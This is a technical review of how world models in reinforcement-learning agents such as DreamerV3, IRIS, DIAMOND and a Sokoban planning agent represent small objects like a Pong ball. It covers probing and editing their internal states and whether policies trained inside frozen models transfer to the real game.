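In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and each scores a point when the other misses. The first to reach 21 wins, so an agent's score for a game, its points minus its opponent's, runs from −21 to 21. Pong involves no danger, but the ball is small and fast, like many hazards, and the outcome depends on where it is. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, studied five agents that learn the game from rollouts, including DreamerV3. Four of the five won easily. The researchers then trained a new policy inside each agent's finished world model, and all five new policies lost heavily in the real game.

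### How DreamerV3 builds its latent state

DreamerV3's latent state $s_t$ has two parts, a memory $h_t$ and a code $z_t$ for the current image $x_t$. In the notation of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The sequence model $f$ updates the memory from the previous state and action. The encoder $q$ computes the code from the memory and the new image, while the dynamics predictor $p$ predicts the code from the memory alone. The agent uses the encoder's code during real play and the predictor's code in rollouts, because rollouts have no new images.

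Three further networks, called prediction heads, use the latent state to predict the reward $r_t$, the continuation flag $c_t$ and the image. The training loss is

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & -\ln p(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid s_t) \\ & + \max(1, D_{\text{dyn}}) + 0.1 \max(1, D_{\text{rep}}) \end{aligned}$$

$D_{\text{dyn}}$ and $D_{\text{rep}}$ both measure the distance between the encoder's distribution and the predictor's. $D_{\text{dyn}}$ adjusts only the predictor, to improve its predictions, while $D_{\text{rep}}$ adjusts only the encoder, to make its codes more predictable. $D_{\text{rep}}$ can therefore lead the encoder to leave out a small, erratic object, because a code without the object is easier to predict. Hafner and colleagues note that simple graphics, in which single pixels can matter, need only weak pressure toward predictable codes. They gave $D_{\text{rep}}$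 a low weight, and neither term has any effect when its value is below 1.

As described earlier, training makes the actor favour imagined actions whose return $R_t$ beats the critic's estimate $v_t$. The size of each adjustment is proportional to

$$\frac{R_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}$$

where $S$ is the spread of recent returns, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A small extra term keeps the actor's choices somewhat random. The critic learns mainly from rollouts too, but also from recorded real rewards, at a lower weight.

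A forecasting error can therefore change what the actor learns. Suppose the ball is heading past the agent's paddle. In the real game, the agent loses a point if it stays still and saves it if it moves. If the ball disappears from the latent state partway through the rollout, both actions earn 0, so the rollout doesn't train the actor to move.

### What reconstruction keeps, and what replaces it

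The reward in Pong is zero at most steps, so predicting it only occasionally trains the model to track the ball. Reconstructing the image with the decoder trains it to do so in every frame, because a missing ball makes the image wrong. Hafner and colleagues compared these two training signals on 14 tasks by preventing either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

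In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed reconstruction from DreamerV3 and tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The Crafter score summarises success rates on 22 achievements, giving extra weight to the rare ones. DreamerV3's published score is 14.5%, but without reconstruction it scored 3.2%. Training it instead to predict a compressed encoding of the next image gave a score of 16.2%, statistically indistinguishable from the original. MuDreamer, which predicts values and past actions instead of images, scored 7.3%.

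A Dreamer agent can thus do without reconstruction if some other training signal covers the whole observation. But that signal may not preserve the same objects. A model that predicts encodings isn't directly penalized for leaving the ball out of both the encoding and the prediction, and the Crafter score doesn't measure which objects each version kept. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), where agents explored without a task reward, DreamerV3 generally did better than two versions without the decoder used for reconstruction, although one of those was strong when it received body-sensor readings instead of images.

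Reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the model retains an object either. *Vision-Language Models Provide Promptable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to published DreamerV3 reconstructions from Minecraft that omit a pig visible in the original image. As with MuZero's decoder, small objects are the most likely to be lost. A Pong ball that covers 2 pixels of a 64-by-64-pixel image makes up only 0.05% of it.

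### Rollouts in which the ball vanishes

Lu and colleagues trained each agent under the Atari100K benchmark, which allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours, of real play per game. The world models in DreamerV3, TWISTER and STORM predict latent states, while the one in Simulus predicts discrete codes for pieces of the image and the one in DIAMOND generates pixels. Other researchers have probed DIAMOND's internal states.

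The researchers then stopped training the world models and connected each one to the same outside controller, a policy trained separately in real Pong. The controller chose an action based on the generated image, the model generated the next image, and so on for up to 512 steps. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's rollouts, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. TWISTER produced impossible bounces, Simulus reversed the ball in mid-flight, and STORM's paddle didn't respond properly to the controller's actions. These are examples, and the same fault could occur in several models.

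The rollouts had looked consistent when the agents' own policies were in control. The faults appeared when an unfamiliar policy took over, much like MuZero's larger errors on actions it rarely takes. The evidence is limited because Lu and colleagues judged the images by eye and reported no failure rates. The 512-step rollouts were also far longer than the 16 steps DreamerV3 uses in training. And a ball missing from a decoded image may still be in the latent state, as MuZero's play in Breakout suggested.

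### Training a new player inside the frozen model

A stronger test used each agent's own training procedure. The researchers discarded the original policy, trained a new one from scratch entirely inside the frozen world model, and had the new policy play 20 games of real Pong.

| Agent | Original agent's score | New policy's score | Atari100K games in which the new policy scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
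| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | Not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

DIAMOND would have needed about 17 days of computing per game for the wider comparison. In Ms. Pac-Man, DreamerV3's score fell from 2,953.5 to 419.0, not far above random play's 307.3.

The drop is too large and too widespread to dismiss, but the individual figures need careful reading. Each comes from a single training run. DreamerV3 was not a strong player under this budget. Its score of −5.5 means that it usually lost, and that score could fall by only about 15 points before reaching the minimum. Some of the drops on the wider benchmark are slight, such as Simulus's fall from 31.6 to 30.8 in the road-crossing game Freeway.

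STORM's results look more like a breakdown than a measure of its model's accuracy. Its new policies scored exactly zero in 13 of the 26 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns more than 10,000 points. A policy that does so much worse than chance has to be stuck in some way, perhaps repeating one useless action. STORM's poor response to actions in the rollouts fits this explanation.

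### Making the ball count for more

Lu and colleagues suspected that the world models learned too little about the ball because it contributed so little to the loss. They used an image-segmentation program to mark the ball in recorded games and added a term for the marked region:

$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i \in B} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $B$ is the set of $n$ image values that belong to the ball, $x_i$ is the true value and $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's value. The term is zero in frames without a ball. Dividing by $n$ makes a small object count as much as a large one. With a 2-pixel ball in a 64-by-64-pixel image and $\lambda = 0.1$, the value chosen for DreamerV3, an error in a ball pixel counts about 206 times as much as the same error in the background.

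The researchers trained world models with and without this term on the same recorded games, then trained a standard image-based policy inside each. The term raised the average score in the real game from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3, from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND, from −20.3 to −8.3 for TWISTER and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21.0. Rollouts improved for DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. In the DreamerV3 example, the ball remained visible and bounced off the paddle correctly.

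The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked $\lambda$ for each model using the same scores they reported. For DreamerV3, a $\lambda$ ten times smaller or larger gave −21.0, worse than with no extra term. Still, with recordings from a second agent, some value of $\lambda$ again helped every model except STORM. A designer could use the same method to help a world model represent a small hazard, but would have to know the hazard in advance and be able to mark it in the image, so the method would not suit hazards without a visible outline, such as heat or a slippery floor.

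### How a poor simulator can train a good player

Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model supplies extra training data by generating variations on the agent's recent experience. New real games keep correcting the model as the policy changes, so it needs to be accurate only near the agent's current play. If the policy learns to exploit an error in the model, the exploit fails in the real game, and training the model on that game corrects the error.

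To test this, the researchers froze the world model partway through ordinary training, while the agent kept playing real games, storing the data and training its policy. All runs continued to 150% of the normal training length.

| Agent | Frozen at 50% | Frozen at 75% | Frozen at 100% | Never frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
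| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

DreamerV3's results fit the explanation best. An agent at 100% of normal training had scored −5.5 in the earlier test, so further practice in a fixed model apparently destroyed a skill the policy already had. Simulus's results contradict the claim that constant correction is necessary, because it scored higher whenever the model was frozen. DIAMOND's results also don't fit, because the earliest freeze should have harmed its performance the most but harmed it the least.

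The results for STORM and Simulus do support the idea that the models are locally accurate. When the models were frozen at 100%, the agents' existing policies scored 20.0 and 18.9, whereas new policies trained from scratch in frozen models scored −21.0 and −11.6. A model can apparently maintain a good policy even if it can't train one from scratch. The table gives one score per condition and no measure of spread, so it isn't enough to determine why the agents differ.

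Keller and colleagues found a related effect with DreamerV3 in Craftax, a faster version of Crafter. Training a policy for longer inside a frozen model helped up to 50,000 updates. By 500,000 updates the benefit had stopped growing, and the agent had become worse at learning from real play afterwards. In a simulated walking task, longer training helped throughout. They also found that a Dreamer model can be a good simulator when its data are broad and the task is simple enough. In body-control tasks with sensor readings, several exploring agents produced models in which a policy could learn a task as well as an agent trained on it directly. In Craftax, the best of these models produced a policy that reached 51% of the directly trained agent's performance.

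Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), starts with a policy that imitates recorded human play, then improves it in imagination. Its policy therefore starts close to the data, unlike the new Pong policies, which had to start with random moves.

### Does the original actor use the ball's position?

The frozen-model test measures how well the world model works as a simulator, not whether the original actor gets the ball's position from the latent state. During real play, the encoder updates that state with every new image, so the actor can respond to the ball even when the model would soon mispredict its path.

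Probes in simpler tasks show that this combination is possible. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* tested DreamerV3 and two other agents on three simulated control tasks. The probes' errors were mostly between 0 and 7% of the control's for positions and between 3 and 22% for velocities. Rollouts were much less accurate. In Cart Pole, DreamerV3's predicted states after ten steps accounted for 64% of the variation in the states computed from the real images, compared with 95% when the agent received the true physical state as input. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) likewise found that DreamerV3 earned 899 of 1,000 possible points in Cart Pole, although its one-second forecasts accounted for an average of only 52% of the variation across three tasks.

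Skilled play is evidence about what the latent state contains. The actors in TWISTER and STORM receive only the latent state as input, and they could hardly win by about 18 points unless it contained the ball's position or something that moves with the ball, such as the opponent's paddle. This argument doesn't apply to DIAMOND, whose policy takes images as input and can respond to the ball in a real frame even if its world model has lost track of it.

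A direct test would first probe for the ball's coordinates, both in states computed from real images and in imagined ones. The experimenter would then move the ball within the latent state and measure how the actor's action probabilities change. Lu and colleagues did neither. *StarWM* (2026) probed Dreamer-style latent states for the colour, shape, size and position of objects, up to 15 imagined steps ahead. In *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues adjusted DreamerV3's memory $h_t$ just before the actor chose an action, and performance in three-dimensional navigation tasks improved. The actor therefore responds to changes in its memory, but the adjustments reduced the model's general uncertainty and did not target any particular object.

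### Health, food and lava in Crafter and Minecraft

Crafter and Minecraft have more obvious safety-relevant variables than Pong, such as health, food, enemies and lava. A non-exhaustive search found no studies that probe for or edit any of these variables in a Dreamer agent's latent state. The available evidence comes from behaviour and from other kinds of agent.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced Crafter, reports that the earlier DreamerV2 learned to dodge arrows and to wall itself into caves at night, away from zombies. Its latent state must therefore have held some information about these dangers, but nobody measured which. In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues intervened on VPT, a Minecraft agent that learned from videos of human play. VPT treated a villager in brown clothes standing under leaves as a tree trunk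 and punched the villager to death.

The closest study of Crafter is *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026). Its agent learned from real play alone and had a critic but no separate world model. The researchers changed single facts in the critic's input and recorded the change in predicted value. In one experiment, they took about 9,500 scenes with water in view, set health to 2 or 9 and the agent's water level to 0 or 9, and either kept the visible water or replaced it with grass. In 82% of the scenes, visible water added the most to the predicted value when both health and the water level were low. The figure for food was 83%.

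The same agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. Just before doing so, it had almost always run low on food, water or energy, but in 57% of cases it still had full health. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the rewards. Each lost point of health reduces the reward by 0.1, so starving from full health reduces it by up to 0.9, while lava ends the game with no penalty. When they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped killing itself and collected more diamonds. The objective therefore seems to have been at fault, although the evidence is incomplete. The researchers edited the input of the critic but not of the policy, which chooses the actions, and they did not test the effect of removing the lava.

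A Dreamer agent with the same rewards could learn the same habit from a perfectly accurate world model. When the model predicts that an episode will end, the imagined return excludes all later reward, so the return rises if that reward would have been negative. The actor would then learn to seek the lava because the model correctly predicted that lava ends the episode. A penalty for death or a separate prediction of harm, like the one in SafeDreamer, would change this.

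## IRIS and DIAMOND: editing a world model's internal state changes its predictions

Nobody appears to have changed the encoded position of a ghost in MuZero's latent state, or of a ball in Dreamer's, and checked what else changes. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) ran a similar experiment on IRIS, another agent that learns Atari games from rollouts, and also probed DIAMOND, one of the five agents in the Pong study. Most of the work uses Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and loses a life when the ball gets past. Pushing IRIS's internal state along a direction associated with the ball or the paddle changed the model's prediction of the next image. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, but the experiment supports this only weakly and didn't measure the agent's actions.

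### Two agents that learn from generated images

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, whose world model has two parts. An autoencoder turns each 64-by-64-pixel image into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and can turn tokens back into an image. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, takes the tokens and actions so far and predicts the reward, whether the episode ends, and the tokens of the next image, one at a time.

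*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley et al., 2024) describes DIAMOND, whose world model generates each new image without tokens. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in three passes, guided by recent images and actions. A separate network predicts rewards and episode ends. The extra passes mattered in the game Boxing, where a single pass left the opponent blurred because the network averaged over the moves the opponent might make. The agent's own boxer stayed sharp because the model receives the agent's action as input.

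Both agents train their policies entirely on rollouts and use the real game only to collect data.

### Where the probes found the ball

Zhang collected 10,000 frames from each of two games, Breakout and Pong, and took the true positions of the objects from the game's memory. At each layer of both world models, Zhang trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear one. The score is $R^2$, the share of a variable's variation that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average. These are the results for Breakout at the best layer:

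| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Probes trained on an untrained model or on shuffled labels all scored below zero. The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score are weak evidence about the world models, because a linear probe does just as well on the raw pixels. But the ball's position is hard to recover from pixels with a linear probe, so the models must have done some of the processing needed to extract it. The estimates of its vertical position are still imprecise, since an $R^2$ of 0.58 leaves a typical error about 65% as large as that of always guessing the average.

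In Pong, linear probes for the ball's position scored 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang plots the score for the opponent's paddle without giving the number, but reports that nonlinear probes scored at most 0.03 higher than linear ones for any variable in this game.

Zhang doesn't say whether the test frames came from different episodes than the training frames, so near-duplicates may have inflated the scores. Such inflation is unlikely to explain the whole result for the ball, since the pixel probe had the same advantage and failed.

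Probe scores depend on both the layer and the type of probe. In one late layer of DIAMOND, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while the nonlinear probe scored 0.91. An investigator using only the linear probe would have concluded that this layer no longer encoded the ball's position. In IRIS, the linear probe already scored 0.83 for the ball's position in the autoencoder's encoder, which runs before the transformer. The score rose only to 0.85 in the transformer.

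### Pushing the state along a probe's direction

For the edits, Zhang took the state $h$ at layer 5 of IRIS's transformer and changed it to

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the linear probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The outcome was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the edit. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

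Stronger pushes changed the prediction more. The correlation between strength and divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle, and at least 0.96 for every variable. At a strength of 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, a sixteenfold difference. Both divergences are small. Changing a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 53% gives a divergence of about 0.002, and changing it to 63% gives about 0.033.

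Zhang takes the correlations as confirmation that the representations are "functionally used, not mere artifacts". However, almost any direction would produce them. A push of zero leaves the prediction as it was, so the divergence $D$ starts at its minimum. Near a minimum, a smooth function grows roughly with the square of the distance:

$$D(\alpha) \approx c\,\alpha^2$$

The direction of the push changes the constant $c$ but not the shape of the curve. For evenly spaced strengths starting at zero, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is 0.96 to 0.97. A random direction with any effect would therefore give about the same correlation as the ball's direction, as long as the pushes are small enough for the approximation to hold.

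Zhang does not report two other measurements that would be more informative: the size of the effect compared with that of random pushes of the same length, and whether the object moved as intended. An experimenter could check the second by decoding the new tokens into an image and locating the ball.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that pushing a language model's internal state along a direction associated with a particular action made the model switch to that action in 3.6% of cases. A random push of equal length did so at the same rate.

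The sixteenfold difference is also hard to interpret, because equal pushes may correspond to very different distances on the screen. A push of strength $\alpha$ changes the probe's estimate of a position by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the probe's original weight vector, which differs between probes. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's, but a fair comparison would move both objects by the same number of pixels. The divergence also grows with the square of the push, so a sixteenfold gap in divergence corresponds to only a fourfold gap in how strongly the probabilities respond.

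The player loses a life when the ball is lost, so an agent would learn the game poorly in a world model that barely responded to the ball's position. The small effect could also mean that the edit failed to move the ball. IRIS's predictions can change by much more, since replacing the single token that covers the score and some of the bricks changed the prediction by more than 1.0, over 500 times the effect of the ball edit.

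### Why one direction may not be enough

Editing a model's internal state along one direction can fail even when a probe works well. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied large video encoders, including V-JEPA 2, which researchers used to plan robot-arm movements. They tried to change a ball's apparent direction of motion, as measured by a probe. Pushing along one probe direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees, when random guessing would give 90. Adjusting all the directions they had found at one layer reduced the error to less than half a degree. They estimate that 40 to 50 features carry the direction of motion in the middle of the network. If IRIS spreads the ball's position across features in a similar way, Zhang's single push changed only part of it.

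Joseph and colleagues also found that probes for physical variables worked best in the middle layers and worse toward the output. A planner that receives only the encoder's output could therefore have less information about a moving hazard than the best probe result suggests. They did not connect a planner, and they measured the effect of their edits as a change in a decoded variable.

An edit can succeed automatically if the probe that supplied its direction also measures the result. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained probes to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones using the internal states of VideoMAE, another video encoder. The best probe, at layer 5, was right 70% of the time. Moving the state at that layer along the probe's weight vector raised the estimated probability of "impossible" to 1, and moving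 it the opposite way lowered the probability to 0. But the same probe produced that estimate. A move of size $\alpha$ along the weight vector $w$ raises the probe's score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ whatever the video contains, so a large enough move must change the answer.

Alam also found that edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and took this as evidence that the relevant representation is in the earlier layers. But the network computes layer 5 before those layers, so editing them could not have changed the output of a probe at layer 5. As a next step, Alam suggests decoding the edited states into video, which would show whether the edits change anything besides the probe's output.

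### What the policies take as input

No edit to IRIS's transformer, including adding a vector to its fifth layer, can change the agent's move during real play, because the transformer plays no part in choosing actions there. The policy is a separate network with its own memory. Micheli and colleagues pass each frame of the real game through the autoencoder and give the policy the reconstructed image.

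The transformer affects the policy only through training. An edit during training could change the next imagined image, which the policy uses to choose its next imagined action, or the predicted rewards and episode ends, which the policy learns from. IRIS trains on millions of imagined trajectories, so editing one of them would barely change the policy. To measure an effect on play, an experimenter would have to apply the edit throughout training and compare the resulting policy with one trained without it.

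The same holds for DIAMOND's image-based policy. A change inside the noise-removing network can affect the policy only through the images the network generates during training. These images matter, since new policies trained inside DIAMOND's frozen world model lost at real Pong.

In a Dreamer agent, by contrast, the actor takes the latent state as input at every step, so editing that state could change the next action immediately. The equivalent place to edit in IRIS is the autoencoder, where changing the tokens that describe the ball would change the reconstructed image, and the policy could respond at once. Micheli and colleagues suggest that a future policy could use the world model's internal representations instead of reconstructed images. Zhang's edits would directly test authority in such an agent if the policy received the edited layer.

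Micheli and colleagues' own results show how loosely better images and better play can be connected. In the game Alien, the autoencoder with 16 tokens often erased the player's character, changed colours and misplaced rewards. With 64 tokens per image, it reconstructed the scene properly. They retrained the agent with 64 tokens in three games:

| Game | Score with 16 tokens | Score with 64 tokens | Human score |
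|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 420 | 570 | 7,128 |
| Asterix | 854 | 1,890 | 8,503 |
| Bank Heist | 53 | 283 | 753 |

In Alien, the images improved a great deal but the score rose by only about a third. Micheli and colleagues think the game is hard to learn even with a good model, since other methods also do badly at it. The agent benefited much more in the other two games. The policy's input passes through the autoencoder during both training and real play, so the change affected both, and these scores don't show which one led to the gains.

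Errors in a few pixels can matter when they change what an object means for the player. Alonso and colleagues compared rollouts from IRIS and DIAMOND in Asterix, where the player collects rewards and avoids enemies. In one IRIS rollout, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and then into a reward again. They found no such changes in DIAMOND's rollout. In the real game, DIAMOND scored 3,699, more than four times as much as IRIS with 16 tokens. They attribute the improvement to the world model because the two agents learn their policies in similar ways. This is plausible, but the world models differ in many ways, and nobody has corrected only the confusion between enemies and rewards to see how much of the score gap it explains.

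### One change of velocity, followed through a collision

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, applied a stricter test to a much simpler world model. Two discs move around a square arena, bouncing off the walls and each other. The model receives noisy positions and velocities as numbers, not images, and keeps a recurrent state of 192 numbers. The test builds on the pair's earlier paper, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, which explains how to construct the edit:

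1. For 1,024 scenes, give the model the original scene and a version in which one disc has a different velocity, and record the difference between the two internal states.
2. Find the four directions that best account for these differences.
3. Fit a linear formula that takes the desired change of velocity and the discs' current motion, and gives the distance to move along each direction.
4. In a new scene, make this correction once and let the model predict 12 steps with no further observations or corrections.

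The edit is

$$z' = z + U c$$

where $z$ is the state, $U$ contains the four directions and $c$ the four distances. Edits along one or two directions failed the researchers' tests, and four was the smallest number that passed. With the number of directions fixed at four, two of three newly trained models passed in both kinds of scene: those with no collision during the 12 steps and those in which the edit changed a later collision. For these later collisions, the model had to work out the consequences of the new velocity, since the edit didn't specify them.

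The controls make this test stricter than Zhang's. Random pushes of the same size failed in all three new models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc did not produce the intended future. The controls also exposed a false success in editing positions. The intended edit passed the basic accuracy test in all three models tested, but so did a random push and no edit. The requested shifts were at most 0.2 units in an arena about 10 units wide, so the unedited prediction was probably already close enough to pass.

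### How the correction moves and still works

Chen and Liu tracked the velocity correction as the model ran. At each step, they subtracted the unedited run's state from the edited run's state and measured how much of the difference still lay in the subspace spanned by the original four directions. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the difference's squared length remained in that subspace, but the predicted future stayed close to the intended one.

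Ordinary motion shows why this can happen. Suppose the state of a ball is just its position and velocity, and an edit adds 1 to the velocity. After one step, the position is off by 1 as well. After $k$ steps, the difference from the unedited ball is $(k, 1)$. The share of its squared length that still lies in the velocity direction is

$$\frac{1}{k^2 + 1}$$

which is 50% after one step and 0.7% after twelve. The correction hasn't disappeared. Most of it has become a change of position, and anyone who knows the rule of motion can calculate where it will be.

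A recurrent network mixes its 192 numbers in a more complicated way, but the same calculation works approximately. At each step, a table of rates called the Jacobian, written $J$, gives how much every number in the next state changes when a number in the present state changes slightly. Multiplying these tables carries the original correction $\delta_0$ forward:

$$\hat{\delta}_k = J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0 \, \delta_0$$

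Applying the same multiplication to the four directions at each step gives a new subspace. This subspace contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the squared difference after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve.

To test whether the moving correction still affected the future, Chen and Liu added the calculated $\hat{\delta}_k$ to the state of an unedited run and let the model continue. A score of 0 means no improvement over the unedited run, and 1 means as much improvement as the original edit gave. They tested nine models on scenes with and without a changed collision. The 18 median scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and 17 were above 0.85. Sixteen of the 18 results also passed every control, including a reversed correction, an edit to the wrong disc and a different edit within the same four-dimensional subspace. Three LSTMs, which have a different recurrent design, gave similar results, although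 their first correction came directly from the state the researchers wanted to reproduce.

Chen and Liu used a single linear formula to forecast how the full edit would change the next eight predicted steps. The typical error was between 19% and 116% of the change itself, and in every model it was larger in scenes where the edit changed a collision. A method that tracks small changes may therefore be least accurate when a slight change of course decides whether two objects collide.

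These results suggest that researchers looking for a hazard in a world model should update the directions as the rollout proceeds. If they checked only the original subspace one step later, they could conclude that the edit had disappeared when it still determined most of the predicted difference.

Chen and Liu's model can take an action as input, but the action was zero in every experiment, and no planner used the predictions. Their edits therefore show that information in the state affects the predicted future, including a collision, but not that it would change a planner's choice of action. To measure authority, they would have to let a planner choose the actions, edit a disc's velocity so that the usual actions lead to a collision, and compare the planner's actions with those it chooses after a random edit of the same size.

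## A Sokoban agent whose plans can be edited

Zhang's edits to IRIS changed the model's predictions, but the experiment did not test whether they changed the agent's moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues found the plan of an agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban in its internal state, changed it, and watched the agent carry out the new plan. Their agent has no explicit world model, so the experiments cannot show whether a planner uses one. But unlike the experiments on MuZero, Dreamer and IRIS, they combine a probe, an edit and a test of the agent's behaviour.

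### Moves that the agent cannot take back

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8-by-8 grid. It pushes a box by walking into it, and it can't pull a box or push two at once.

To push a box right, the agent has to stand to the box's left. If the box is in the top left corner, the agent would have to stand inside the left wall to push it right, or inside the top wall to push it down. The same walls block any push left or up. The box can therefore never move again, and the level is unsolvable unless that corner is a target.

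The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses a little for each step. The game has no penalty for reaching a dead end, so the mistake appears in the training data only as reward the agent doesn't earn, like a lost life in Ms. Pac-Man.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates this memory in three rounds, called ticks:

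$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n-1}) \quad \text{for } n = 1, 2, 3$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board and $s$ is the memory. The network chooses its move after the third tick. It learned from 250 million steps of play to choose rewarding moves and estimate future reward, but it was not trained to predict the next board. It solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

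### A plan laid out on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would record, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each value can be up, down, left, right or never. The agent's actions in the rest of the game determine the correct values.

They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games on different levels. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. Control probes received the visible board instead. The F1 score combines how often a predicted direction is right with what share of the true cases the probe finds, and a perfect score is 1. The ranges cover the four directions.

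| Input to the probe | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Visible board, one square | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| Visible board, 3×3 squares | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.72–0.80 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.80–0.84 | 0.81–0.88 |

The separate scores for each direction matter because the agent never pushes a box off most squares. The one-square control scored 0.96 for "never" in the box task but missed nearly every push.

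The plan seems to be a map of arrows rather than a list of moves. Probes that used a whole layer's activations to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than their controls.

Decoding the map after each tick showed routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans predicted its actions more accurately.

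Extra time also helped the agent avoid some dead ends. In one set of levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target right away blocks the corridor for good. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps of standing still to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is consistent with the agent building its plan backward from the far end, so that in long corridors the plan reaches the entrance too late to prevent the push.

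The researchers also changed the walls during play. When they added a wall that blocked the planned route, the decoded plan switched to another route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of five examples. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the counts aren't success rates.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. Their edits, like Zhang's, added a probe's weights to the internal state, here the weights $w_k$ for answer $k$ to the square's numbers $g$:

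$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent set off along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The controls used random vectors of similar length, and the table gives the controls' standard deviation over five vectors.

| Layer edited | Walking: probe | Walking: random | Pushing: probe | Pushing: random |
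|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

Some random vectors worked surprisingly well. The agent has only two routes, so any edit that makes it avoid the short one may send it down the other. The pushing result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random edits there almost always failed.

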